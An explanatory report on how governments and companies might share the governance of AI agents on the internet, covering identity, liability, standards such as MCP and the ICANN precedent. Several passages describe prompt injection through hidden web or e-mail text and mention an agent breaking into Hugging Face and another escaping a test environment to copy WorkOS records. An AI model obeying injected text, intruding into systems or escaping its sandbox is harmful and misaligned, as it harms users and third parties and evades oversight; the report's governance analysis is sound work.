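# Public-private partnerships for governing AI agents on the internet

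## AI agents on the internet and why governing them is a shared task

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal someone has given it. Its tools may include a web browser, a payment account, a company's database or a connection to another program. Companies now provide the public with agents that shop, book travel and manage accounts, and these agents do much of their work on websites and payment systems that others own. Control over what an agent can do is therefore divided among the companies that build agents, the businesses that run them, the operators of the sites they visit and the governments with jurisdiction over any of these. One way to coordinate them is a public-private partnership, a standing arrangement in which government bodies and private organisations share a governing task, such as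 writing standards or exchanging warnings.

### What makes a system an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, defines an AI agent as a system that works in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and plans again. A language model does the planning, and ordinary software around it (the "harness") turns the model's text into clicks and requests and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

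Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only answers, an AI agent can take actions. *Agents of Change*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, uses the example of planning a dinner. A generative-AI application lists restaurants and free evenings, while an agent books the table and sends the invitations. If the application makes a mistake, the customer has a bad list, but a mistake by the agent can leave the customer with a table on the wrong night, and the restaurant may lose money.

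Scripts act, but only along a path that a programmer fixed beforehand. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Saadé (2026) point out that trading bots and ad-buying platforms had feedback loops and some memory long before language models. These systems did not have an open-ended set of actions. An observer could list in advance most of what a trading bot might do and how it might fail, but nobody can write that list for an agent that picks its own tools and intermediate steps.

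A web crawler fetches pages in bulk, either to index them for a search engine or to gather text for training a model. It does not log in or buy anything for anyone. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, and its *Content Independence Day, one year on* attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025.

Every AI agent involves three roles. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer configures it and puts it into use; one company may do both. In law, "agent" means something different: someone with authority to act for a principal, whose acts may legally bind that principal. Tang and Saadé use the word only in its technical sense. Calling a program an agent does not determine whether its purchases legally bind anyone.

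### How much web traffic comes from agents

Headlines about machines outnumbering people online mostly concern crawlers and other bots. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare attributes 57.5% of webpage requests to bots and that the French technology group Thales puts bot traffic at 53%. Agents account for a small part of that traffic. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports that, of the AI-driven traffic the security company HUMAN observed in December 2025, training crawlers made up 74%, scrapers that fetch pages in real time 24%, and agents 1.7%.

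*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives a more direct count. Of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November 2026, 0.2% were agents browsing for a person and 44% were bots. The bot share is lower than Cloudflare's largely because Packer counted only visitors whose software runs JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, which leaves out the simplest bots. The sample is small, with a few dozen customers of a detection service that Packer's firm sells, and many of them presumably had bot trouble already.

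By October 2026, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched late that summer (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agent traffic on the sites HUMAN protects was 2.6 times as high in October as in September, and about eight times as high as in August. Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the requests.

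Most of these visits are for research. HUMAN found that 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. Microsoft's analytics service Clarity found that 25% of agent sessions reached one (cited in Packer). These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one session can contain dozens of requests. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Cequence on 281,627 agent visits in mid-October. About one in seven went beyond reading and comparing to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, and these visits most need rules.

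### A traveller's agent, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a traveller in mid-April has a flight and a hotel room booked for 3 June. When her meeting moves, she tells an app on her phone to shift the trip two days later and spend at most $300. The deployer is the small travel company that runs the app, and it rents the app's language model from a large AI developer.

The app sends her request to the model, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a plan, and the agent opens a browser on a rented server and searches the airline's site, the hotel's site and two price-comparison sites. The text of every page goes back to the model, which uses it to plan the next step. A network provider, which protects the airline's site from attack, checks the traffic and lets it through. The agent then signs in to the traveller's airline account through an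 identity provider, a company that vouches for logins, and she taps "approve" on her phone. The agent pays a $240 change fee with her stored card, confirms a new flight and moves the hotel booking.

The hotel now expects her on 5 June, but her flight is booked for 6 May. She does not read the confirmation e-mail and learns of the mistake at the airport on 5 June, seven weeks after the agent made it.

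The model may have misread a page. The travel company's software may have written the date as 05/06, which an American form would treat as 6 May. A comparison site may have contained hidden text that steered the agent towards a particular flight, or the airline's page may have reset the date when it reloaded. Each organisation has evidence about some of these possible causes, and each can stop or undo a different part of the transaction.

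| Organisation | What it can see | What it can stop or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text that the deployer sends to the model, the model's replies, the deployer's account | Refuse a request; suspend the account |
| Deployer (the travel company) | The traveller's instruction, the agent's settings, each tool call and its result | Pause the agent; require approval before payment |
| Websites (airline, hotel, comparison sites) | Visits to their own pages, logins, form entries, bookings | Block a session; ask for another check; reverse a booking |
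| Network provider | Source, timing and volume of traffic to the sites it protects | Block or slow the traffic |
| Identity provider | Which account signed in to which service, and when | Withdraw the login |
| Payment network and card-issuing bank | Merchant, amount and time | Decline or reverse the charge |

To find the cause, an investigator would need to compare several of these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says such an inquiry requires logs of all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, documents showing which version was running and what had recently changed, and details of the tools, down to the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. The deployer's log would show what date its software sent, but only the airline could confirm what date its form received. Because seven weeks had passed,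 some of the evidence may have been gone by June. The paper notes that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer where it detected a breach of its rules, and that some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for no storage at all. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing or detached logs as a normal feature of agent deployment.

A person harmed by a stranger's agent must first find out whose agent it was. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the affected site has a record of the agent's actions but nothing that identifies the model's vendor or the account behind it. The vendor has logs tied to accounts but no efficient way to find the right session among many concurrent ones. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, each company investigated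 its own side, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can solve single cases like this by hand, using platform records and legal process, but they worry about the volume of cases, because each one needs its own inquiry across several organisations.

The ability to repair the damage is divided in the same way. The travel company can switch off its agent but cannot restore the seat. The airline can rebook her, but its records show a valid login and payment, with no reason to doubt either. Her bank can only return the $240. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building logs and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting them. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping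 the trail of logs coherent, but nobody runs such software across an airline, a hotel and a card network.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of interacting agents by how much governance the parties share, and their scheme also fits this case. If the airline ran the agent on its own site, one organisation would govern everything. If the airline, hotel and travel company joined a marketplace with agreed rules, governance would be "federated". The traveller's agent worked in the remaining setting, the open internet, which has no central authority and where failures can arise that "no single organisation's controls can reach". The table doesn't include a government either, because none took part in the transaction, but a court or regulator may be the only body able to compel the others to hand over what they know.

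### Identity, responsibility and security

Tang and Saadé sort the difficulties into three, and the traveller's case contains all of them.

Identity comes first because the other two depend on it. Websites recognise people by their accounts and assume that whoever logs in is the one acting. An agent can log in once and take thousands of actions, sometimes for more than one principal, and the airline's log attributes them all to the account holder. Few agents identify themselves. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate between July and September 2026, as Lagonsin reported in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (2026). Muse, for example, appears to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Attackers also pose as agents. During one October week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under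 the name of a popular agent, all from attackers trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page. That was about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries, Pogorelec reports. Arkose and Cequence both sell defences against such traffic and have an interest in making it look large, but a site that trusted the name a visitor gave would have been wrong in both cases. Cryptographic proof of identity exists and could replace these names if agents carried it.

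Responsibility is harder to settle through engineering. The traveller gave a clear instruction and approved the login. The travel company chose the software, the developer trained the model, and the airline designed the form. Tang and Saadé judge that the law of principals and agents, product liability and contract law each give only partial guidance on who should bear such a loss. This uncertainty already has commercial effects. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the financial-data company PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents cannot take full part in the online economy until payments and liability are resolved.

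The security problem arises because an agent reads text from strangers while acting with its user's authority. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or e-mail, a technique known as prompt injection, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Ezell and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a single malicious e-mail extract confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Tools that are safe separately can also be dangerous when used in sequence. For example, if an agent reads a comparison site and then fills in a passport number, instructions in the site's text could change where it sends the number.

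Sites that block all agents would turn away many legitimate sessions. Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots. One agent, Instinct, used techniques common among attackers, which made 96.8% of its sessions look risky, but Arkose linked none of them to an attack. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tang observes that revoking an agent's access after something goes wrong helps only as far as the organisation can see what the agent has already accessed, changed or exposed.

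### Four kinds of partnership

Governments and companies can share the work in at least four ways, and the public side contributes something different in each.

Governments and companies can write standards together. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a programme to do this. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Government brings the participants together and pays for research, while companies do much of the drafting.

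Companies and governments can exchange information. If a comparison site finds hidden instructions on its pages, a warning would help every deployer whose agents read such pages. Companies already share warnings about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), member organisations that usually serve one sector. Governments also give and receive information through these centers.

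Companies and police can run joint operations as well as talk to each other. If a gang used agents to steal from airline accounts, a developer could suspend the gang's model access and a network provider could block its traffic while police seized its servers. This would combine the companies' technical reach with the police's legal power to search and arrest.

The last kind is private rules backed by public law. A card network's rulebook determines which party pays a disputed charge, and merchants accept the rulebook by contract. Courts enforce the contract, and legislation may limit its terms. A similar rulebook for agents could settle who pays for the flight on 6 May without a new statute on AI.

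### Norms, standards and laws

All four arrangements produce or apply rules, which take different forms. An agent norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how agents or those who run them should behave, such as "an agent should identify itself before it logs in to someone's account." A technical standard is a published specification that lets independently built systems work together, or lets testers hold them to the same requirements. For this norm, a standard would specify what the agent's message contains, how its operator signs it and how a website checks the signature. Standards bodies develop these documents by an agreed procedure. The best-known is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. Publishing a standard obliges nobody to use it, whereas a law creates an obligation that a public authority can enforce.

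Any of these can exist without the others. Meta and OpenAI account for so much agent traffic that a norm they both followed would change what many websites see, even if no legislature acted. But a law requiring agents to identify themselves would achieve little if websites had no common way to check the claim. If a norm, a standard and a law had all been in place in April, the airline would have known that a travel company's agent was changing the booking and whom to call about it. It would still have needed the travel company's logs to learn why the date was wrong.

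## Dividing the work among governments, companies and standards bodies

Governing AI agents involves several separate jobs: paying for research and measurement, writing specifications, running registries, testing agents, receiving incident reports, making companies comply and compensating people who suffer losses. To do any of these well, an organisation needs the knowledge, a reason to make the effort and enough authority for others to accept the result. One organisation rarely has all three, which is the practical reason for sharing the work.

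### Who is suited to each task

Developers know most about their own agents and can afford to study them, but they gain from flattering results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore proposes that governments fund the measurement of AI capabilities as a public good, as they already fund NIST's work on measurement standards. The law would protect the measuring institutes from the companies whose systems they test. The institutes would need budgets to recruit expert evaluators from the professions, since governments employ few such experts.

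Companies are better placed than governments to write specifications. Their engineers know what information agents and websites need to exchange, and the companies lose business if their products do not work together. Rivals can agree on the text in a standards body, and governments can bring them together, as NIST is doing through its AI Agent Standards Initiative.

A registry is an authoritative list, for example of which company is responsible for which agent. Firms that sell domain names already know how to run one and can charge for entries. A private registry becomes authoritative once enough websites check it. Official identity, however, depends on governments, because only a government can confirm that it issued a particular passport.

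A developer can test an agent before release with full access to the model, and a deployer can test its own settings, but neither has much reason to publish a bad result. Outside testers would publish it but often cannot get the access they need. A government can demand that access by law or as a condition of buying the agent.

A company that reports an incident risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others, who can then protect themselves. A regulator can require companies to report but may receive only the legal minimum. Companies may tell a members' organisation more, and sooner, though it cannot require them to report.

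Only legislatures, regulators and courts can compel a company that has not agreed to any rules. Card networks and large websites can enforce their contracts by shutting out a deployer that breaks the terms, but they have more reason to protect themselves than people outside the contract.

Victims want compensation but usually have the least evidence. The traveller at the airport could not have shown whose software changed her date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an Australian paper, proposes using private law to divide rights and liabilities among the developer, the deployer, the platform operator and the other party to the transaction, with terms suited to each deployment. Courts would still have to handle cases involving people who never signed a contract with those terms.

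The last column of the table is a judgement about who should do what, and does not describe current practice.

| Task | Who has the knowledge | Who has the incentive | Who has the authority | Suggested division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research and measurement | Developers; outside specialists | Governments and buyers; developers only when results may flatter them | Governments, through public budgets | Government pays, independent institutes measure |
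| Writing specifications | Engineers at developers, websites and network providers | Companies whose products must work together | Standards bodies, by consent | Companies draft, government convenes |
| Running registries | Domain-name and identity companies; governments for official IDs | Operators that can charge for entries | Websites that choose to rely on the registry; governments for official IDs | Private operators with outside oversight; government confirms official IDs |
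| Testing | Developers and deployers | Companies, to find faults; outsiders, to publish them | Governments, through law and purchasing | Companies test first, independent testers check |
| Receiving incident reports | Each affected company has a part | Companies that could be hit next, more than the one reporting | Regulators can demand; members' organisations can ask | A members' channel for warnings, a public authority for serious incidents |
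| Compelling compliance | Companies know the systems, regulators know the law | Governments and people at risk | Legislatures, regulators and courts; private bodies within their contracts | Government, with contracts covering routine breaches |
| Compensating victims | Developers, deployers and websites have the evidence | Victims | Courts; card networks and insurers within their contracts | Private schemes for routine claims, courts for the rest |

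### Chan's argument for private infrastructure

Several of these tasks involve building agent infrastructure, the shared systems and protocols outside an agent that identify it, carry its permissions and shape its dealings with others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives it three functions: tracing actions to an agent or a person, influencing how agents interact with the world, and detecting and remedying harm. Governments paid for early internet protocols, but Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that they mostly do not need to pay for agent infrastructure.

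Chan's argument depends on who would pay for each kind of system. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have a commercial reason to build spending limits, read-only permissions, previews of an agent's actions and ways to undo them. An agent is also more useful to customers if websites admit it. Website operators want to keep out spam and fake reviews without turning away buyers. Developers and website operators therefore both gain from systems that identify agents and let approved ones in. Agents that deal with other agents need common protocols, and Chan expects existing standards bodies to supply much of this by extending protocols already in use.

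Companies have little commercial reason, however, to protect against systemic risks, meaning failures that spread across many organisations, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on the stability of the whole economy. Chan's examples of such protection are a system for spotting large-scale failures across companies and a "circuit breaker" that would temporarily restrict agents in an emergency, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing too far.

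Chan also asks whether private infrastructure would be secure, treat all agents equally and work with rival systems. Companies can underinvest in security when customers do not notice it, yet private firms championed the encryption that now protects most web traffic. A website could quietly favour one developer's agents, and a platform could keep customers from leaving by making its identity system unusable elsewhere. He saw no evidence of either problem when he wrote, but recommends watching for both.

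He finds only one case where government clearly has to act. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID to a supplier, the government must provide a way to check it, such as a public cryptographic key. In other cases he recommends monitoring. Consumer agencies could test new agents, cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses, and statistical agencies could track where people use agents. If private systems failed, governments could convene companies, regulate them or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure.

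Chan concedes that companies do not always follow their incentives, and that governments may lack the skill to build good infrastructure or may build systems that people avoid for fear of surveillance. His examples also suggest a weakness in waiting for evidence, since in two of them the evidence that persuaded the United States government to act was a financial disaster. It created its council for monitoring financial stability after the 2008 crisis, and its securities regulator standardised trading halts after the 1987 crash.

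Other writers object to private control even where private provision works. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that infrastructure for settling who is legally answerable for an agent should be "sovereign and independent", and that people with duties like those of officers of a court should own or at least control it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) asks whether governments should offer a public agent or subsidise private ones, so that people without money also have a useful agent. A company with a commercial reason to build a system may have no reason to serve people who cannot pay for it. Chan's analysis leaves out unequal access, as he acknowledges.

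### A registry and a shared alarm

Agent names are a good test of Chan's argument because companies expect to make money from them. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced plans to launch the Agent Name Service, a system for identifying and finding agents through the internet's existing domain name system. Alan Wallace's *Every Agent Needs a Name* (CircleID, 2026) traces the service to GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would gain if every agent needed one. The project had eleven named backers when it formally launched in November, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce.

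Private firms have therefore supplied a registry, as Chan predicted, and a competing system. Identity Digital, another domain company, developed DNSid, a narrower system in which an agent's owner publishes a signed record in the domain name system. In September it moved the work into a new company. If websites adopt different systems, the result will be the interoperability problem that Chan wanted governments to watch for. The Agent Name Service is also immature. Wallace cites a June review that found only mock cryptography in its reference software.

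Researchers who test AI agents might remain outside such a registry, as an incident in October shows. Someone copied records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login software. A week later, WorkOS announced that the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. The company had not traced the agent to its owner, but the researcher came forward after reading the company's first notice.

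A registered name would have helped WorkOS only if the researcher had obtained one beforehand and the agent had presented it. The burden of registering falls on the owner, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whom the agent might harm. A shop has a commercial reason to register its agent, because websites may then let it in. The owner of an experimental agent that nobody intends to release has no such reason, and a criminal has a reason not to register. The market for registered names can therefore grow quickly without covering the agents that investigators most need to trace.

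A shared warning system would benefit outsiders even more. Chan imagines several businesses that use the same developer's agent to manage their stock. An attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website, and the agents start placing bad orders. Each business sees a few odd purchases of its own, and only someone who could compare anonymised records from all of them would recognise an attack.

The first business to share its records might reveal trade secrets or a costly mistake, while its competitors would benefit from the warning. Developers still have some reason to cooperate, since a widespread failure would damage the whole industry's reputation. Chan notes that leading AI companies already have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. But competition may keep companies from sharing enough to prevent a crisis, and outside researchers may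 never see the data. Public money or a legal duty is therefore much easier to justify for the alarm than for the registry.

### Proposals for sharing the work

Tang and Saadé also conclude that governments and companies must act together, because the risks from agents are spread across many organisations. Their April 2026 white paper gives partnerships only three paragraphs, however. They argue that large technology firms can build their own systems of control, while small firms and public agencies need shared guidance, reference designs and ways to report incidents. Early warnings about misuse and spreading failures would also allow the rules to change as agents change.

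Those paragraphs do not say which public body should take part, who would receive the warnings, who would pay or what would happen to a company that ignored the guidance. Their one example is the Coalition for Secure AI, described as bringing together "industry heavyweights" around shared safety practices, with no mention of a role for government. The paper is more specific about how companies should divide work among themselves. Model providers would document what a model can do and its safety limits, platform providers how it may connect to other systems, and deployers the permissions they give it. As a starting point for discussion, the paper also suggests deciding in advance whether developers, deployers or both should be liable for harm.

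The paper draws on published literature, interviews, and closed workshops and roundtables held between 2024 and early 2026. Participants mostly spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. This encourages frankness about failures, but readers cannot tell how many participants held a view or who employed them. Microsoft funded the work, and Saadé is a product manager for AI security at Cisco. Both companies have a commercial interest in the rules for agents. The Institute for Security and Technology says its funders do not determine its conclusions, and the paper's suggestion that developers might bear liability does not favor Microsoft. The paper is best read as informed opinion from people close to the industry, and it leaves most of the table above blank.

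Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, attribute part of the difficulty to how experts divide the subject. Internet governance specialists deal with infrastructure, standards and digital rights, while AI governance specialists deal with how companies train models and whether the outputs are safe. Neither field fully covers an agent's permission to act for someone. Komaitis and Chowdhury want the separate efforts on agent identity, permissions and communication to form an "authority layer" for the internet, based on verifiable human delegation. A website could then check who authorised an agent, what it may do, for how long and whether the permission is still valid. In the traveller's case, a permission that specified 5 June could have let the airline's system reject a booking for 6 May.

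The proposal does not settle who would run this layer. It describes the technical standards as easier than the question of who divides responsibility when powerful companies are negotiating. Governments have begun to bring the two fields together. In July 2026 the United Nations scheduled its first formal dialogue on AI governance in Geneva for the same week as a review of its much older process on the information society. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) argue in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the new process will succeed only if it applies lessons from the old one.

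Internet governance and AI governance may not combine easily. The internet grew from open protocols and many separate networks, while a few companies control the leading AI models. At a session of the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) records a suggestion from the same session to concentrate on the points where AI and the internet meet, because the incentives may be clearer there. Agents are one such point, since developers need websites to admit their agents, which gives websites something to bargain with.

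Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes that government reward companies for cooperating. He observes that much of the benefit of a firm's security goes to its partners and the wider public, so the firm will spend too little on it. Under his "social contract", boards would take responsibility for AI security, and companies would test their systems, record where models and training data came from and report AI incidents. Companies that met the standard could receive government contracts, protection from liability, tax relief or other rewards. Government could turn the requirements into regulation only if the rules avoided duplication and passed a cost-benefit test, and rules that failed the test would expire.

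Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, argues that governments may use private capability while authority and accountability remain public. Writing for CEPA, a US policy institute, he draws this principle from a White House memorandum that lets vetted companies carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal groups, with written government approval for each operation.

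For agents, Baldoni proposes that governments define in advance when a hosting company may intervene on its own systems. The company could revoke an agent's access, isolate it or suspend it, because these steps are narrow and reversible. Public authorities would have to decide on anything further, and entering another country's systems would always require government authorisation. The proposal gives each side a definite role, which Tang and Saadé do not attempt. It also requires officials who can judge a company's technical claims, and Baldoni warns that without them public authority "exists only on paper".

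### The domain name system as a precedent

Government and private bodies have long shared responsibility for the domain name system, a registry on which the whole internet depends. It matches names, such as an airline's web address, to the numbers that computers use to find each other. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. The US government originally funded and ran much of the system through contractors. In 1998 it transferred coordination of the system to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new non-profit company in California.

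For the next 18 years, each change to the root passed through three organisations. ICANN processed the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, checked that ICANN had followed its procedures. Verisign, a domain company, then edited the file. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) describes its role as "largely clerical". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), NTIA never refused a change. But its contract with ICANN reassured people that someone could step in if ICANN ran out of money or fell under the control of one interest.

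The arrangement irritated other governments, some of which wanted a United Nations body to take over. In March 2014 NTIA offered to give up its role if the internet's users, companies and engineers could agree on a replacement. The plan had to keep the system secure and open, and NTIA would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental successor.

Many participants in ICANN worried that nobody would be able to control its board once the US government stopped overseeing it. *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (Drazek, Carter and colleagues, 2022) describes how a working group ran 38 "stress tests" on paper, of scenarios such as ICANN becoming insolvent or being captured by a government. ICANN and Verisign also ran a new system beside the old one for 90 days to check that both produced identical root files. The process took a year longer than planned, and the government's contract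 expired on 1 October 2016.

The participants replaced NTIA with the Empowered Community, made up of five bodies representing address registries, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, individual users and governments. It can reject budgets and bylaw changes, remove directors and enforce its decisions in court. Governments hold one of the five positions and cannot use these powers alone.

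Drazek and colleagues, who took part in the transition, judged five years later that the reforms were working as intended, and took it as a good sign that nobody had yet needed the new powers. One stress test had shown that ICANN could cancel an agreement requiring regular reviews of its accountability, so the designers wrote the reviews into its bylaws. Even so, ICANN failed to start the review due in December 2023, and its board postponed it in 2024 and again in 2025.

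The committee for individual users tried to challenge the delay. Any one of the five bodies can begin a challenge, but it needs a second body's support to take it further. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* reports that no other body joined in 2025. The country-code group shared the concern about delays but thought ICANN should redesign the reviews before holding another.

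In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change to pause the reviews, and the users' committee (ALAC) objected again. In its letter to the other bodies, the committee suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way" (ALAC, 2026). Again nobody joined, and the challenge ended on 9 June without a vote. ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), published later that month, would restore an accountability review every five years but allow ICANN's constituent groups to postpone it.

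Domain names kept working after the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, which suggests that a private body can run critical infrastructure without a government approving each change. The powers meant to replace that oversight are better suited to emergencies than to slow neglect. They did work when the bodies that hold them agreed. In July 2026, four of the five bodies approved changes to ICANN's most protected bylaws, and the fifth, which represents governments, abstained.

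A registry for agents would begin with less leverage than ICANN had. Companies that run top-level domains have to deal with ICANN because a domain missing from the root does not work in an ordinary browser. But an agent can still open a website without being in any registry, as Muse does. The US government also held a contract that it could refuse to give up until ICANN accepted its conditions, and no government has a similar contract over agent identity. Governments might gain comparable leverage by setting terms for access to official ID checks, the one service that Chan says only they can provide.

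### Whether industry would write its own rules

Critics of partnership say it lets companies write their own rules. Michael Palage, an intellectual property lawyer and longtime participant in ICANN, makes this charge in CircleID's *ICANN is Broken* (2025). He argues that when the companies that run and sell generic domains vote together, they can in effect veto any policy that would hurt their business. The share of attendees who said they came from the domain industry rose from 17% at ICANN's 55th meeting to 39% at its 66th. Work on rules for services that hide a domain owner's identity began in 2013 and was still unfinished more than a decade later. After 25 years, participants had not agreed on what makes an owner's registration data "accurate". Stricter rules in either area would raise the companies' costs.

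Milton Mueller, who co-wrote the favourable 2022 review, replied to Palage below the article. He agreed that ICANN should not ignore its bylaws. But he wrote that its founders intended a form of private self-government, and that the trademark owners who want stricter rules are another industry pursuing its own interests. In his view, if the parties cannot agree, there should be no policy. He also blamed the US government for ICANN's weak accountability before 2016, arguing that everyone knew Washington had the final say and lobbied it instead of using ICANN's own procedures. His reply weakens the case for restoring government control, but he does not answer the complaint that the companies who would bear the cost of a rule can block it.

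ICANN has an independent review process for complaints against its board. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, 2026), a claimant in a dispute over the .africa domain reports winning a ruling that the board had broken its own bylaws. The claimant says a procedural doctrine then kept evidence of staff misconduct from reaching trial. This is one side's account of a long dispute, but it shows that a complainant can win a review and still lack a remedy.

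The same danger exists in proposals for AI. Clinton would define "reasonable security" by a handbook that his own association helped write, and companies that followed it could qualify for protection from liability. He says outside organisations, including PwC and MIT, have assessed the handbook's practices and found them effective. Even so, an industry group would have helped write the standard that could limit its own members' liability.

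Companies will have to do much of the drafting of rules for agents, because they understand the systems and a specification written without them might not work. But if the same companies also decide whether the rules are strict enough, test their own compliance and control the route for complaints, the result is self-regulation. Others can do those jobs. Publicly funded independent institutes can test compliance, and the people whom agents might harm can have the right to start a challenge without first finding an ally among the companies.

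Inviting a wider range of people helps only if they can affect the decision. The committee behind Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* includes staff from Google, Microsoft and Mastercard alongside civil-society groups, but it can only make recommendations. Voting rights are also little use to people who cannot afford to attend meetings. Palage complains about ICANN's spending on travel, but credits that spending with enabling the users' and governments' committees to act as a check on the domain companies.

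Governments can also legislate when a partnership fails to agree. Palage points out that the European Union did this for domain registration data through its NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, while ICANN was still discussing the issue. The companies kept their veto within ICANN but had none over European law.

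## How technical standards for agents are made

A technical standard for AI agents often begins when one company solves its own problem. The company publishes its solution and others build it into their products. A standards body may then take over the text, resolve objections and publish a version that testers can check products against. A government can commission this work, write a first draft, bring the drafters together or pay for the tests.

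### From a problem to a tested product

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, has gone through most of this sequence. In 2024, a developer who wanted an agent to use a calendar, a customer database and a file store usually had to write a separate connector for each. Ten applications and 20 tools could require 200 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and tool needs one piece of connecting software, for a total of 30.

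Anyone can notice such a problem, but somebody with engineers to spare has to decide that it is worth the engineers' time. Will Carter, who leads AI policy at Google, described another problem at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. He said that security systems assume "bots are bad" and may therefore block legitimate agents (Digital Watch, *WS #283 AI Agents*, 2025). Work can stall at this stage if the people with the problem employ no engineers, or if nobody agrees on what the problem is. Carter said there was no consensus definition of agentic AI, and that policymakers mostly asked him what agents were.

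Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and alone decided what the first version contained. Under the protocol, an agent application requests a list of functions from a tool's server. The list includes a description and the expected inputs for each function. The model chooses a function, the application sends the call to the server, and the server returns the result.

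Any company can publish a specification, and anyone can submit an "Internet-Draft" to the IETF. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless its author renews it. Many drafts go no further because nobody else implements them. Patents can also stop a draft, since companies hesitate to implement something that a competitor could later charge them for. Standards bodies therefore require participants to disclose relevant patents, license them, or both.

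Each company decides whether to implement a draft. The first to do so gains little, because a protocol for connecting products is useful only when other products use it. Anthropic made the decision easier for its Model Context Protocol by releasing free software and some ready-made connectors with the specification, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all announced support by May 2025. Implementation also exposes ambiguities in a draft, because two products may fail to connect if their engineers read a sentence differently.

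Competitors do not like to depend on a text that one rival can change at will, so a successful draft often moves to a neutral body. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. At the IETF, supporters of a proposal usually hold an open meeting to find out whether enough people understand the problem and will work on it. A steering group of senior engineers then decides whether to charter a working group. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on whether to start work on a standard, and several must commit to providing experts. A proposal can fail at this stage because its author will not give up control, or because people who agree that a standard is needed cannot settle its scope.

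The next step is to resolve objections. The first version of MCP did not specify how a remote tool should check that an agent had permission to use it. The project added a method in March 2025, but engineers objected that it made each tool's server issue its own permissions, which was awkward for companies with a central login system. The June version separated issuing permissions from running the tool. A small group of maintainers makes such decisions for MCP, and the lead maintainers can overrule the others.

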